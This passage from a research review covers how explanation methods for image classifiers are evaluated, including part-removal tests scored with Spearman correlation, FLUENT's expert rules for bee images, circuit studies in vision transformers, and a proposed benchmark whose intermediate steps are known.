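To estimate how important each part is, they remove it and record how far the logit falls. They then compare the ranking of the parts with the ranking from an explanation, using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ:

score = ½ + ½ × average ρ

A score of 1 means the rankings always agree, and 0 means they are always reversed. The researchers tested 24 combinations of classifiers and explanation methods on this measure and several others. B-cos networks, the kind FaCT is based on, did better overall than other methods applied to the same underlying network. But every method was weak at ranking the parts by importance.

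Knowing a bird's parts doesn't reveal the steps the classifier takes. Two classifiers could depend equally on the beak, even if one detects it in an early layer and the other builds it up from curves and colours. Hesse and colleagues also treat each part as if the classifier processed it separately, which excludes interactions by design. They write that evaluating explanations "beyond individual concepts is not yet sensible", because most explanations give separate scores. But five parts can be present or absent in only 32 combinations, so researchers could use the dataset to render every version of a bird and calculate all the interactions among its parts.

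*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called FLUENT and tests it on synthetic images and photographs of bees, which also come with known rules. Experts supply rules such as "fuzzy hair on the body and dense hair on the hind legs" for a type of bee. FLUENT trains predictors for the concepts and chooses the rule that best fits their outputs and the predicted class, accounting for how often each predictor makes mistakes.

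The correct rule describes the bee, but the classifier may have used something else. A classifier could recognize the bee by its background, and FLUENT might still choose the correct rule because its concept predictors detected the hair. Mirhaji and colleagues say that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process. Their test therefore measures whether the method finds a correct description of the image.

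Neither FunnyBirds nor FLUENT checks a whole trace. The classifiers with planted biases in earlier sections, such as the one that relied on a black border, come closer because researchers know part of what the classifier uses, but they still don't know the steps between the border and the prediction. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) studies connections inside vision transformers, but it judges a circuit mainly by how well the circuit recovers the original model's performance, and two different mechanisms could recover that performance equally well.

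A full test would need an image classifier whose intermediate steps are known, like the transformers in InterpBench. Researchers might train one so that "curve" affects "wheel" but not "headlight", and confirm this by editing the activations. They could then apply a tracing method that has no access to the classifier's design, and check whether the resulting graph has an edge from "curve" to "wheel" with the right effect size, and no edge from "curve" to "headlight".
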